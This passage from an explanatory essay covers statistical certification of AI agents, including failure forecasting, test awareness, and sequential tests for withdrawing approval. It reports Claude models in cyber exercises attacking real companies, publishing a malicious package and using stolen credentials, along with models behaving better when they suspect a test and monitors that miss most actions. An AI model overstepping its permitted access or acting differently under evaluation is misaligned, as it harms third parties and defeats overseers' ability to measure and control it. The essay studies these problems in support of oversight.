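4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the far end approximately follows such a line.

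Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. For a tenfold increase in rarity, the size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. On the fitted line, it keeps shrinking by the same factor, to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 queries should therefore be expected to contain one with a p of about 1.7%, far higher than that of any test query.

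Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as one that increases its own power, under different instructions from developers. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

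This is impressive for predicting events that the tester has never seen, but a factor of ten is a large error for a certificate. If the permitted rate is one in a million, the forecast has to be well below one in ten million for the developer to be comfortable, and even then there is no bound like δ on the chance of a mistake. The line can also miss a danger entirely. If one unusual kind of query causes failures and the test set contains no queries of that kind, the ten worst test queries provide no information about it.

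The method also requires many episodes to test an agent. Jones and colleagues collected 100 to 500 responses per query when they estimated p by repeated sampling. For an agent, each response would be a whole episode, so a test with 1,000 tasks would take at least 100,000 episodes.

Their largest deployments were 1,000 times the size of the test set, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same distribution. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) later examined this second condition in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety evaluations and in comparable situations during real use, where agents working on long tasks met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use.

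For those six models, the error was on the safe side, since an agent that passed the evaluation would probably do better in real use. But the same error would cause some good agents to fail the evaluation, and the error for another model could go in the opposite direction.

### Tests in the wrong environment

Some tests have run in a different environment from the one the testers intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during exercises that required a model to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

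In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

In policy-testing terms, the testers were sampling from different transition probabilities than they believed. Publishing a package on an isolated network affects only the exercise, but on the open internet, strangers install it. A certificate based on these runs would have described an isolated system, when the system tested was connected to the internet.

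Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In its first report, on July 30, it wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of what the prompts said. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that some of their actions were reckless. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

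These incidents were rare among the tests, but similar behaviour was common once researchers recreated the situation. The first search covered about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access and found six that attacked real systems, about one in 23,500. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality.

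One incident also shows the value of restarting an agent from a saved point. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic repeatedly restarted the same model from the record at that moment, it backed off in only about 5.5% of the runs. A tester who had only the original run could not have known that stopping was so unlikely.

Correct settings would not have prevented every incident. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*,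 found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A certification test that follows this recommendation would score such a run as a failure.

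### Models that consider whether they are in a test

In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A certificate assumes that test probabilities carry over to deployment (the transport assumption). This assumption can fail if an agent acts differently when it thinks it is in a test, because signs of testing are then part of the state, and the tester has sampled mostly states that contain them.

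Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test episodes, its measured failure rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

If the agent suspects it is being tested in only 10% of real tasks, its failure rate in use is about 18%, compared with 1.8% in testing. With a limit of 10%, it passes the test but exceeds the limit after release. Running more test episodes would only make the 1.8% estimate more precise.

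But the 96% figure alone does not show that anything like this happens. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks whether or not it suspects a test could produce the same 96%, and its test results would carry over to deployment. An agent can also consider that it is being tested without believing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates awareness of being tested from its effect on behaviour. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, this measure does not show how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

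Experiments that vary what the model knows are more informative, but so far they disagree. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one sentence saying it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large would be enough to reverse many certification decisions.

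Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the model in every harmful run believed at least part of the situation was fake. Such a model might behave better in real use than in the test, but only if it recognised that the use was real, which Mythos 5 had failed to do. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness with a fixed safety margin, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the task.

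No finite test can exclude a change in an agent's behaviour after the test ends.

### Approval that can be withdrawn

A regulator can approve an agent provisionally, keep testing it on the work it does and withdraw approval if the evidence no longer supports it. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules of this kind for driverless cars, designed from the start to change with the technology. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars released early might improve faster on the road and save more lives overall. It also gives the main argument against early release, which is that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry.

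The betting test for episodes can do this if the tester bets on failures instead of successes. With a failure limit of 10%, the stake doubles after every failure and shrinks to 8/9 after every success. The regulator withdraws approval if the stake grows from 1 to 100. An agent that meets the limit has at most a 1% chance of ever losing approval this way.

The table gives the leading term for an agent that is too unreliable from its first day, with the best bet for each failure rate.

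| True failure rate | Tasks before withdrawal | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2,200 | 260 |
| 20% | 104 | 21 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |

The 1% guarantee protects good agents from losing their approval, but it doesn't limit how long a bad agent can keep it. An agent that starts well and then deteriorates can stay approved for a long time. If the agent fails on 5% of its first 1,000 tasks, the stake shrinks almost to nothing. If the failure rate then jumps to 20%, the stake needs about 1,840 more tasks to reach 100, and the agent fails on about 370 of them.

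CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, avoids this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But even a good agent will then eventually lose its approval by chance. To keep such false alarms at least a million tasks apart on average, the regulator has to wait until the stake reaches a million before withdrawing approval. Detecting the jump to 20% then takes about 310 tasks, of which about 62 are failures.

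The amount of harm done before the test withdraws approval depends mainly on how far the true rate exceeds the permitted one. If driverless cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, a test at δ = 0.05 would withdraw approval after about 15 deaths, roughly half of which human drivers would have caused anyway. If an agent causes disasters at ten times a permitted rate of one in a million runs, a test at δ = 0.01 withdraws approval only after at least three disasters, and about four on average, which is too late if even one is unacceptable. If both rates were lower by the same factor, the test would take longer, but the number of disasters would be the same.

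If an agent works faster than people can score its tasks, it can fail many more times before a tester notices. Suppose it handles 100,000 tasks a day and scores take a day to arrive. If it fails on 20% of tasks, it fails 20,000 times before the tester sees the first result, even though the test needed only 104 scored tasks. A developer can limit these failures by releasing the agent to a few users first and expanding only as scores come in.

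The test also depends on detecting failures. If monitors catch only half of them, an agent that fails on 20% of tasks appears to fail on 10%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the agent will probably keep its approval. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But a monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

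A regulator can act sooner by counting warning signs as well as harm. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p among the queries a model actually receives, and using it to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. California's regulators used a simpler warning sign when they barred Waymo from freeways six days after its cars entered a closed lane, although no one was hurt. They had imposed a similar restriction in May, after which Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The regulators could tell that the corrections had not worked well enough because cars in a closed lane are easy to see.
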